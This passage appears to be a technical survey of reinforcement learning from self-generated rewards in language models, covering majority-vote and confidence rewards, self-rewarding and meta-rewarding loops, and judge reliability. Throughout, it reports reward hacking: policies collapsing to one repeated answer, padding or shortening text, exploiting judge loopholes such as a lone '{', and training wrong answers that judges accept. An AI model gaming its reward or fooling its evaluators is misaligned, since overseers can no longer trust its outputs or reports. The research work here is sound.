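He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 mathematics problems, one per run, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 runs, the model became more confident in its greedy answer, but whether that answer was correct did not change. In two runs the greedy answer went from wrong to right, and in one it went from right to wrong. In the two runs that improved, the highest-scoring of the sampled solutions was usually correct even though the greedy answer was not.

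Sharpening can still raise accuracy across a whole dataset. If a model answers every question correctly 60% of the time, the correct answer is always its most common one, so it ends up right on all of them. Training on one problem also changes answers to others. He et al. trained the model separately on each of six problems, mostly rewarding wrong solutions each time, and its answers to two unrelated problems went from wrong to right.

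### Early gains and collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes over 32 solutions per problem. They compared this with the same training on known answers and tested both on recent competition problems. On two of three training sets, training on votes worked about as well as training on known answers. Training on each of the three sets roughly doubled the model's accuracy at its peak.

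On the third and hardest set, DAPO, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy rose as fast as with known answers for the first 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is a clear case of reward hacking, since an answer the model always gives wins every vote. Training on the easier MATH set led to the same collapse when it continued beyond two passes through the data.

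He and colleagues compared five rewards on DAPO with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found three patterns of decline:

- *Gradual decline*, under majority voting and self-certainty. These two rewards lasted longest, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data.
- *Shortening*, under raw probability. Each further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so the model raises its reward by writing less.
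- *Repetition*, under average log-probability and negative entropy. Text that repeats itself is easy to predict, so padding an answer with repeated phrases improves the average.

Tuning the training settings changed when the collapse occurred. With the most stable combination of settings, it occurred after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable, although their longest runs used one small model and one dataset.

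How long a model can train before the reward fails seems to depend on the model. He and colleagues trained seven models on majority votes and recorded the step at which the reward's accuracy fell below 1%. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on known answers, so a short run on majority votes could help a developer choose a base model. The researchers say this test needs no known answers, but they define the reward's accuracy as its agreement with the true reward, and measuring that requires known answers.

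### Delaying the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO with known answers and stopped when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was also near its peak at that point. This method requires only a small amount of ground truth.

Fixing the votes in advance also helped. The original model supplied all the majority answers before training began, so the policy could no longer raise its reward by making its answers uniform. Training stayed stable and reached about the same final accuracy. Updating the votes during training had added risk without much benefit. In another experiment, the researchers trained only on the third of problems where the model's solutions agreed most. The collapse came much later, and accuracy was about as high as when training on all of DAPO with known answers.

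Very small training sets avoid collapse for a different reason. He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, while 512 or more led to reward hacking. With few problems, the model's answers to each one soon agree, and the reward stops changing the model. Developers can use this for *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer. Shafayat and colleagues found that this worked somewhat better than taking the model's majority vote without the extra training.

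Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy called Co-rewarding, which takes a second vote on a rephrased version of the question. In He and colleagues' notation, a solution's reward is

r(y) = 1[ y matches the vote on the original ] + 1[ y matches the vote on the rephrased question ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. If the original wording leads to 12 and the rephrased one to 15, both answers earn 1 and neither has an advantage over the other. The method can thus catch mistakes that depend on the wording. A mistake that survives rephrasing earns the full reward of 2.

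### Three measures of bias, and voting by ensemble

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, measure what goes wrong in more detail. Let rᵢ be the reward that the i-th of G solutions receives, and rᵢ* the reward it would receive from a check against the known answer. Their three measures are:

- *Noise*: (1/G) · Σ |rᵢ − rᵢ*|, the average error in the reward.
- *Self-feedback bias*: 1 − (1/G) · Σ |rᵢ − r̃ᵢ|, where r̃ᵢ is the reward that the policy would give based on its own solutions alone. It is 1 when nothing else influences the reward.
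- *Symmetry bias*: FN/FP − a/(1 − a), where FN is the reward that right answers should have received but didn't, FP is the reward that wrong answers received, and a is the share of right answers. It is zero if errors are equally common for right and wrong answers, and negative if the reward is too generous.

If 15 is the right answer in the earlier example, the vote misjudges seven of the eight solutions, the five that end in 12 and the two that end in 15, so the noise is 7/8, or 0.88. Rewarding by vote share reduces it to 0.59. If 12 is right, the vote has no noise and rewarding by vote share has 0.31. The softer reward therefore lowers the noise when the majority is wrong but raises it when the majority is right. Symmetry bias is more informative when calculated over several questions together. Suppose there is a second question on which seven of eight solutions are right, and so is the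 vote. Across both questions, 9 of 16 solutions are right, so the ratio of right to wrong solutions is 9/7. FN/FP is 2/5, and the symmetry bias is 0.4 − 9/7 = −0.89.

Tan and colleagues varied each kind of bias separately while training a small model on arithmetic. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. For the same amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. A strong link between the reward and the policy's votes helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

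Their remedy, RLER, weakens that link by training two policies on different parts of the data and pooling their votes. Each policy writes eight solutions. The reward is a mixture,

r = α · (1 if the answer wins the pooled vote, else 0) + (1 − α) · (the answer's share of the pooled vote)

where α is the pair's confidence in the winning answer. When that confidence is low, the method also trains on fewer of the solutions that won. At the end, it merges the two policies' weights into one model.

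Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, both in per cent:

| Reward | One attempt | At least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Written verdicts by the model | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of the vote | 27.1 | 31.6 |
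| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Known answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Tan and colleagues describe RLER as 6.2% better than the best earlier self-given reward and 3.6% worse than a reward based on known answers. These are relative differences, equal to 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

Every self-given reward in the table lowered the share of problems that the model could solve in eight attempts. Such a loss is expected from sharpening, because right answers that were in the minority become too rare to turn up. RLER and Co-rewarding reduced the loss without eliminating it. Someone who plans to sample many answers and check them with a program might do better with the model as it was before this training.

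### Gains from random rewards

Some of the accuracy gained in such experiments may have nothing to do with the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, one of which was a coin toss. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard benchmark. The gains, in percentage points, were:

| Reward | Gain |
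|---|---|
| Known answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the original model | 27.1 |
| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Majority voting thus beat random rewards by less than 6 points. On the 2025 edition of AIME, held after the model's training data ended, rewards based on known answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Random and wrong rewards generally failed on Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues also tried an existing majority-voting method on ten models, and it worked consistently on Qwen models but often not on others.

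Their first explanation was a habit of this particular model, which wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions even though it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right much more often than the rest, and training on almost any reward raised the share with code to about 90% or more. This doesn't explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could favour code, since right and wrong solutions receive the same reward on average.

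Shao and colleagues' revised paper of February 2026 focuses on why training with random rewards can improve accuracy. GRPO uses *clipping* to limit how far a single batch of solutions can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit of 0.72 but not the upper limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but clipping stops only some of the downward pushes, so the model's common habits become more common. When the researchers turned clipping off, accuracy no longer improved reliably but rose or fell by chance. They now write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

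Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on Qwen but not on Llama, and attributes them to benchmark problems in Qwen's training data, which the model learns to recall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of the network that produce this recall. However, it treats every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, so it would also count any real improvement as memorisation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, and reports the effect with training data that isn't among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. The model almost never wrote code for these puzzles before or after training, so a switch to code can't explain the gains. Gupta and Joshi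 list three competing explanations and consider the question open.

These results weaken the evidence for confidence rewards, because Shafayat and colleagues used the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as did Tan and colleagues in their main experiment. They don't eliminate that evidence, because Tan and colleagues report similar improvements on Llama models, and some rewards in their table did far worse than others on the same Qwen model, so the content of the reward clearly mattered. Shafayat and colleagues also describe making only one update per batch of solutions. Clipping has no effect in that case, so a coin-toss reward might have achieved much less in their set-up. Neither paper's main comparison includes a coin-toss reward, which would have shown whether the confidence rewards did better than random ones.

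A fair test of a confidence reward would run the same algorithm with random rewards, on models from several families and on problems published after their training data ended. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest a comparison that takes less compute, in which the trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompting alone is hard to beat. When Shao and colleagues made it begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without further training.

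## Rewards taken from the model's written verdicts

Training a model on its own written verdicts can change which answer it prefers, because the model can give its highest score to an answer it rarely writes. A confidence reward, by contrast, makes the model surer of the answers it already tends to give. Training on verdicts can also change how the model judges, because the same model writes the next verdicts.

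### The self-rewarding loop

In the standard example, from Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B repeatedly scores its own answers and is trained with DPO on pairs of the best and worst. A fixed chat model generates new prompts in the style of those written by humans, and an answer can earn one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.

The researchers count the initial fine-tuning on human-written answers and examples of scoring as the first of three rounds. Only the second and third rounds used rewards the model gave itself, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs respectively. The win rate below is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one by GPT-4 Turbo. Judging accuracy is how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

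| Version | Win rate | Judging accuracy | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | – | 65.1% | – |
| Round 1: scoring examples added | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Round 2: first self-scored pairs | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Round 3: second self-scored pairs | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Judging accuracy rose by 16.6 points. Training on the scoring examples, which the researchers had selected for agreement with human rankings, accounted for 13.6 of those points, and the loop added the other 3. The test used answers written by people, so it doesn't show how well the model judged its own answers. Accuracy also depended heavily on the scoring prompt. Before the model was trained on the scoring examples, its accuracy was only 26.6% with a prompt that described the five grades as alternatives instead of adding up points. Tied scores may explain why this is so far below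 50%.

The improvement in the answers is harder to interpret because they more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers. Yuan and colleagues themselves compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and also favoured the later versions. But *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports running the loop on the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct, where nearly all the improvement came from length. The win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while the length-corrected win rate rose from 23.5% to 24.0%.

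The loop also did not help Llama 2 70B with questions that have definite answers. Between the first and third rounds, its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues note that their prompts contained little material of this kind.

### Judging one step at a time

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge each step of a mathematical solution, because a single score for a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. The model proposes six next steps and compares them in pairs. The best and worst become a preference pair for DPO, and the solution continues from the best. If all six do equally well, the model goes back a step.

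The researchers compared this method with the original loop on two Qwen2.5-Math models. Over three rounds, it raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 51.3% to 55.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the 72-billion-parameter model. With the original loop, which scores whole answers, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.1% and the larger model's fell from 57.1% to 55.8%.

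Two of the benchmarks are short competitions that have a large effect on these averages. Without them, step-by-step judging gained 2.6 points on the smaller model and 1.3 on the larger, and whole-answer scoring gained 0.9 and 0.2. Step-by-step judging still has an advantage, though a smaller one, and the larger model no longer appears to decline. The model's skill at judging steps also came partly from other models, since its 4,167 training examples contained judgments by OpenAI's o1 that agreed with a reward model trained on labelled solution steps.

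*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) trains a model to alternate between reasoning and criticising its reasoning. The researchers found no robust gains from using the criticisms of individual steps as a reward, at least in the form they tried. The model was too lenient at first, giving negative verdicts in 4% of cases when the correct share was 29%. A reward for accurate criticism raised the share of negative verdicts to 21%.

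### Judging the judgments

In Yuan and colleagues' loop, DPO trains the model only on its answers, and any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role, the *meta-judge*, so that the loop trains judging as well. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each one eleven times. For the answer whose scores vary most, the same model compares the judgments in pairs and decides which is more accurate. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgments together. To keep answers from getting longer, the researchers preferred the shortest answer among those with nearly the highest score.

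Over four rounds, the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. The same loop without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the meta-judge. On a harder set of prompts, the model scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points.

The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. The model picked its best and worst answers from a set of seven, and after four rounds GPT-4 agreed with its choice 64.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% without the meta-judge. On pairs where GPT-4 had a stable preference, the figures were 57.4% and 53.0%, and guessing would give 50%.

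The meta-judge also developed a bias towards higher scores. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63.0% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. This trained the judge to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The researchers trained the judging only in the first two rounds. A meta-judge can correct a judge only if its own comparisons are accurate, and nothing outside the model checked them in this loop. If the meta-judge had continued to favour high scores, the scores of all answers would have approached 5 and the reward would have stopped distinguishing between them.

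### When the verdict and the implicit reward disagree

A model trained with DPO can rank two answers by its written verdict or by its implicit reward, which measures how much training has raised or lowered each answer's probability. DPO uses only the implicit reward, so the two rankings can differ.

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with the self-rewarding loop and compared the two rankings after each round. On newly written pairs, the rankings disagreed 49.5% of the time after the first round and 52.5% after the third, close to the 50% expected by chance.

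This doesn't mean that both rankings are worthless. Suppose the written verdict is right with probability u and the implicit reward with probability v, and their errors are independent. Then

rate of disagreement = u(1 − v) + v(1 − u)

If u is one half, the rate is one half for any v, so written verdicts no better than chance can produce this result by themselves. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, this model's written verdicts were right only about 50% of the time, and the implicit reward did better.

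The two also disagreed on about half of the pairs from the previous round, on which the model had just trained. On those pairs, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the training labels, which are the previous version's written verdicts, so the new version's verdicts must often have contradicted its predecessor's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the judge may have improved and corrected old mistakes, or may not have improved enough to be reliable. Its accuracy on RewardBench supports the second explanation.

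Their remedy is to train only on pairs for which both rankings prefer the same answer. If one judge is right 60% of the time and the other 70%, with independent errors, they agree on 54% of pairs and are right on 78% of those. But if the first judge only guesses, they are right on 70% of the pairs they agree on, which is no better than using the second judge alone. Filtering by agreement helps only if both judges are better than chance and don't make all the same mistakes.

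Zhou and colleagues combined the filter with other changes, including a loss that brings the two rankings closer together. Over three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-corrected win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. The original loop left it at 10.7%, and a separate reward model brought it to 15.9%. The researchers then repeated the last round, which had started from 18.5%, removing one part at a time. Without training on the agreed pairs, the win rate reached 22.4%, so the filter accounts for about 2.5 points of that round's 6.4-point gain. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics stayed between 36% and 37% throughout.

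### Agreement between successive versions

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, look for agreement between two versions of a model. They worked with Llama models of about 7 billion parameters, for which training on written scores lowered performance from the first round. They therefore ranked answers by implicit reward instead. For each prompt, the current model writes five answers, and both it and the previous version rank them. Kendall's τ compares the two rankings:

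τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Five answers make ten pairs. If the versions agree on the order of eight, τ is 0.6. The *consistency rate* C is (τ + 1)/2, averaged over all prompts, which is simply the share of pairs in the same order, here 0.8. If a is the answer with the highest reward and b the one with the lowest, training then minimises

C · L(a preferred to b) + (1 − C) · L(b preferred to a)

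where L is the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO has C = 1 and keeps pushing the implicit rewards of the two answers apart. The weighted loss is lowest when σ(d) = C, where d is the difference between the two rewards. For C = 0.8 that is d = 1.39, and for C = 0.5 it is zero, so two versions that agree only by chance teach the model to treat the answers as equal.

Wang and colleagues describe this as learning from the pairs on which the versions agree. However, their algorithm uses one value of C for the whole dataset, so clear-cut and doubtful pairs get the same weight. The algorithm makes a whole round of training more cautious but doesn't identify the bad labels.

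The table shows average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions after two self-rewarding rounds. The last column shows the accuracy when the rewards came from a separate reward model that also had access to known answers, instead of from the model itself.

| Model | Before the loop | Loop without weighting | CREAM | Outside reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% |
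| Llama 2 | 49.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% | 59.4% |

For Llama 2, the weighting prevented a collapse, but the gain was only about a tenth of that from the outside reward. Consistency rose much more than accuracy. By the last round under CREAM, successive versions of Llama 3 ranked 92% of pairs the same way, but the rankings were right on at most 70%. Consistency also rises if both versions favour the same kind of wrong answer.

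### Self-reward fidelity

Agreement within a model can't reveal an error that both rankings share, so a developer also has to compare the model's verdicts with an outside standard. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, call the result of this comparison *self-reward fidelity*. With r as the model's reward, o as the reference reward, and both between 0 and 1,

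fidelity = E[ 1 − |o(x, y) − r(x, y)| ]

where the average is over answers that the current model writes. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is the share of verdicts that match the reference. The reference in this study was GPT-5, so "safe" and "correct" below mean safe and correct according to GPT-5.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions from a safety dataset and labelled its own answers safe or unsafe. Three rounds of the self-rewarding loop raised the share of safe answers from 89.9% to 92.2% and the model's fidelity from 84.8% to 91.1%. The researchers then repeated the training several times, reversing some correct verdicts in the first round to lower the initial fidelity.

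They also ran a control with a frozen judge. It shared the first round, including the reversed verdicts, but after that a copy of the original model judged the answers while the policy continued to train. The table gives changes in the share of safe answers, in percentage points:

| Initial fidelity | All three rounds | Last two rounds | Last two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | 0 to −0.1 |
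| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | 0 to −0.1 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

Training helped at a fidelity of 84.8%, did almost nothing at 80.6% and did harm at 76.3%. The effect of the first round alone (the second column minus the third) was +1.9, +1.1 and −0.5 points in the first three rows. Moderately wrong verdicts did little direct damage, and nearly all of the harm came after the first round, only when the judge changed with the policy.

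The control used the original judge, frozen at a fidelity of 84.8%, and nobody reversed its verdicts after the first round. The experiment therefore shows that the damage spread through the judge, but not that a policy can withstand a frozen judge that is wrong this often in every round. Freezing also did slight harm when the judge was good. Without any reversed verdicts, the loop with a frozen judge ended at 91.5%, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary loop.

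### Why there is no general threshold

Zhu and colleagues found that the fidelity below which training becomes harmful depends on the model and the task. Llama-3.2-3B started with a fidelity of 71.8% on the same questions. Ordinary self-rewarding, with the model's verdicts left unaltered, cut its share of safe answers from 88.6% to 45.4%. With CREAM's weighting, the share still fell to 56.4%. The model improved only when the researchers corrected enough of its verdicts to raise its initial fidelity above about 77%.

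Part of the reason is that fidelity mixes two things. In the notation used earlier, with a as the share of right answers and t and f as the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts,

fidelity = a·t + (1 − a)(1 − f)

On the safety task, a judge that called every answer safe would have had a fidelity of 89.9%, higher than the model's 84.8%. A fidelity of 84.8% is compatible with any value of t − f from about −0.06 to 0.83, so the judge may have been no better than chance. On MMLU-Pro, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen-3-4B answered 62.4% correctly and had a fidelity of 89.4%, so t − f must be at least 0.72. Three rounds of self-rewarding raised its accuracy to 69.6%. When most answers are right, a developer should measure t and f separately rather than rely on fidelity.

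A rough estimate of fidelity needs few labelled answers. For the trained Llama-3.1-8B, Zhu and colleagues' estimates had a standard deviation of 3 points with 32 labelled answers and 1.1 points with 256. The smaller sample is enough to detect a collapse in fidelity, but not to distinguish 80.6% from 76.3%.

### How errors spread through shared parameters

The policy and the judge are one network, so each training step that changes the answers can also change the verdicts. Let g be the gradient of the loss on answers, and let h be the gradient of a loss that measures how badly the model judges. A training step changes the parameters by −η·g, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the judging loss then changes by

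− η · ⟨h, g⟩

The inner product ⟨h, g⟩ is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. For example, if a model has two parameters, with h = (1, 2), g = (2, 1) and η = 0.01, the inner product is 4 and the judging loss falls by 0.04, so learning to answer also improves the judging. This may be why Yuan and colleagues' judge improved in rounds that contained no examples of judging.

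The verdicts determine which answers the model learns to prefer, so wrong verdicts change g. If they change g to (1, −2), the inner product is −3 and the same step raises the judging loss by 0.03. The next round's verdicts are then less accurate, which can distort g further. A frozen judge breaks this cycle because the training steps don't change its parameters. Zhu and colleagues prove the result for a single step and leave open whether repeated steps must end in collapse.

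Their proposed fix lets the judge change, but more slowly. They take 16 questions with answers and calculate, for each, which changes to the parameters would alter the score

log P("safe") − log P("unsafe")

They then halve each training update's component in those directions. To a first approximation, this halves the update's effect on the 16 verdicts and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. It adds 2.4% to the training time and needs no correct labels.

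Llama-3.2-3B gave 88.6% safe answers before ordinary training. Afterwards it gave 84.4% with this fix and 45.4% without it. The three other models in the study scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with the fix than without it. When the researchers chose training prompts on which the judge was unreliable, Llama-3.1-8B ended at 85.2% with the fix and 74.5% without it. Freezing the judge instead worked better for Llama-3.1-8B, at 87.7%, but worse for Qwen-2.5-7B, which ended at 79.4% compared with 81.7% with the fix.

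The fix removes helpful changes to the judge along with harmful ones. In ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B, 45% of what it removed, measured by squared size, would have improved the judging and 40% would have harmed it. All four models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The comparisons between methods come from single runs, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

### Self-judging in large models

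The developers of large commercial models that judge themselves don't rely on the models' verdicts alone. According to the data-labelling company Kili Technology, self-judging in *DeepSeek-V4* reduces the need for large-scale human annotation but still requires evaluation data built around written scoring guides. Kimi K2's judge continues to be trained on problems with known answers. Both arrangements let the judge change but give it a source of correction that Yuan and colleagues' loop lacks after the first round.

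DeepSeek's strongest version matches leading closed models on many benchmarks. This is weak evidence about how well self-judging works, because most of those benchmarks have known answers, while the model rewards itself on tasks that don't.

Two systems from autumn 2026 also combine self-judging with outside information. *AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about sound recordings. A copy of the model scores each line of reasoning against a reference. The training reward is an equally weighted sum of this score and a reward for the final answer, so a persuasive but mistaken line of reasoning can still earn part of it.

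If a model has to write its own scoring criteria, it can apply them perfectly and still reward an answer whose faults they don't cover. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, normally uses GPT-5.4 to write criteria for each attempt and to score it. The researchers also had the policy, Qwen3.6-27B, write criteria for 1,024 attempts. It wrote an average of 3.8 per attempt, compared with GPT-5.4's 5.1. Most of its criteria resembled one of GPT-5.4's, but it missed most of the criteria on GPT-5.4's list. Two sets written by GPT-5.4 also differ, but they overlap more than the policy's set did with GPT-5.4's.

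## Training that produces wrong answers the judge accepts

Freezing the judge stops errors from spreading through shared parameters, but even a frozen judge can become less accurate during training, because its accuracy depends on the answers it sees. Suppose a policy makes several kinds of mistake. Kind k makes up a share qₖ of its wrong answers, and the judge accepts a fraction fₖ of that kind. The false-positive rate is then

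f = Σ qₖ · fₖ

Training changes qₖ, the share of wrong answers that are of kind k, but not fₖ, the rate at which a frozen judge accepts that kind. In an invented example, ordinary slips make up 98% of wrong answers and a rare kind of mistake makes up the other 2%. The judge accepts 5% of the slips and 95% of the rare mistakes, so f = 0.068. If it also accepts 90% of right answers, it easily meets the condition t > f. But the rare mistake earns an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for right answers, so training favours it over everything else. Once it makes up 80% of wrong answers, f rises to 0.77.

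The first flaw a policy learns to exploit may not be the one that fools the judge most often. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied replies such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", which some judges mark as correct even when they are given the right answer. For each trick, they multiplied the probability that the policy writes it by the probability that the judge accepts it, and called the product its *exposure*. With 256 answers per training step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step, while one that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about once. Policies learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick to take over had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. Developers therefore need to test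 how often the policy writes each trick, as well as how often the judge accepts it.

The policy exploited the judge only on problems it rarely solved. GRPO scales rewards so that an accepted answer in a group of eight counts for 2.47 if it is the only one accepted and 0.54 if six are. On hard problems, a trick is often the only answer the judge accepts. Only 19 of 174,760 answers used these tricks at first, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them through fine-tuning. Policies without this fine-tuning did not exploit the judge within 300 steps.

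Reward hacking can occur without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly edit college application essays using its own scores and comments. The model's scores rose, while human ratings stalled and then fell. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the difference between the model's scores and people's was no longer significant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts.

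### Zhou's experiment on grade-school mathematics

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgments of its answers to math problems. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and scored each one without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer an answer it had accepted over one it had rejected. The model had to answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low.

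After two rounds of training, the model accepted 94% of its own answers to 1,319 test problems, up from 72%. Its accuracy was 21% before training and 20% after. These figures are averages over three runs. In longer runs of five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy did not clearly change.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy follows from the two error rates. With a as accuracy, the judge accepts a share a·t + (1 − a)·f of all answers. Subtracting a gives

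gap = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t)

where 1 − t is the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Since f can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative,

gap ≤ 1 − a

Before training, the model accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and 96.4% of right ones. The gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51, and training raised it to 0.74, close to the ceiling of 0.79. About two-thirds of the final gap existed before training because this judge was already lenient. The 8-billion-parameter version began with a stricter judge, which accepted 44% of wrong answers, but after training the same judge accepted 93%.

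The judge initially accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones, so the condition t > f predicts that accuracy would improve. It did not, likely because the condition uses averages over all questions. If all four answers to a question are wrong, the preferred answer in the training pair is wrong too, and the model can only learn which wrong answers look better. With accuracy near 20%, this must have happened often.

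Zhou ran a control with the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that exactly matched the known ones. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. With the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The judge's reward therefore widened the gap, although the small gain in the control shows that accuracy had little room to improve in this set-up under any reward.

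The answers themselves had changed. When the original, untrained judge scored them, it too accepted more of the wrong ones. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and cleanly laid out, but they contained arithmetic mistakes. Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of them. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, in the run where the effect was smallest:

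| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma together | 44% | 55% |

### Why a panel of judges did not help

In the last row, an answer counts as accepted only if all three judges accept it. If their mistakes after training were independent, the panel would accept 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of wrong answers. The panel actually accepted 55%, barely less than the 56.8% Llama accepted alone.

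Zhou explains this with a model in which all judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let s be the plausibility of a wrong answer and uᵢ(s) the chance that judge i accepts it. If every uᵢ rises with s, then

E[ u₁(s) · u₂(s) · u₃(s) ] ≥ E[ u₁(s) ] · E[ u₂(s) ] · E[ u₃(s) ]

The left-hand side is the share of wrong answers that every judge accepts, and the right-hand side is the share they would all accept if their verdicts were independent. Training that raises s makes every judge more likely to accept a wrong answer, so a majority vote or any similar rule also fails. The argument assumes that all judges share one scale of plausibility, but their verdicts on wrong answers were only moderately correlated, at 0.29 to 0.38, so each judge must also respond to other things.

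Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, outside the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Outside evidence can catch mistakes that a panel's members share. In *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel without access to sources wrongly accepted 44 of 190 scientific claims, 21 of them unanimously. Checking the accepted claims against abstracts of the relevant papers reduced the number to 2. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

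### Making the judge commit to its own answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer if it was uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and the policy's answer passed only if the two matched. This judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout.

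The test had only 128 questions, so 1.2% means the judge accepted a single wrong answer. But on the full test set, when the judge solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers, it also accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, along with 97% of the right ones. A Llama judge that committed to its own answer first accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

The method works because a wrong answer can pass only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. To do that, the judge has to be wrong, so

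f ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong)

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, which gives a ceiling of 7%. The judge that accepted 71.9% was far above that ceiling. If it did solve each problem before comparing, as instructed, the answer it was shown must have influenced its solution.

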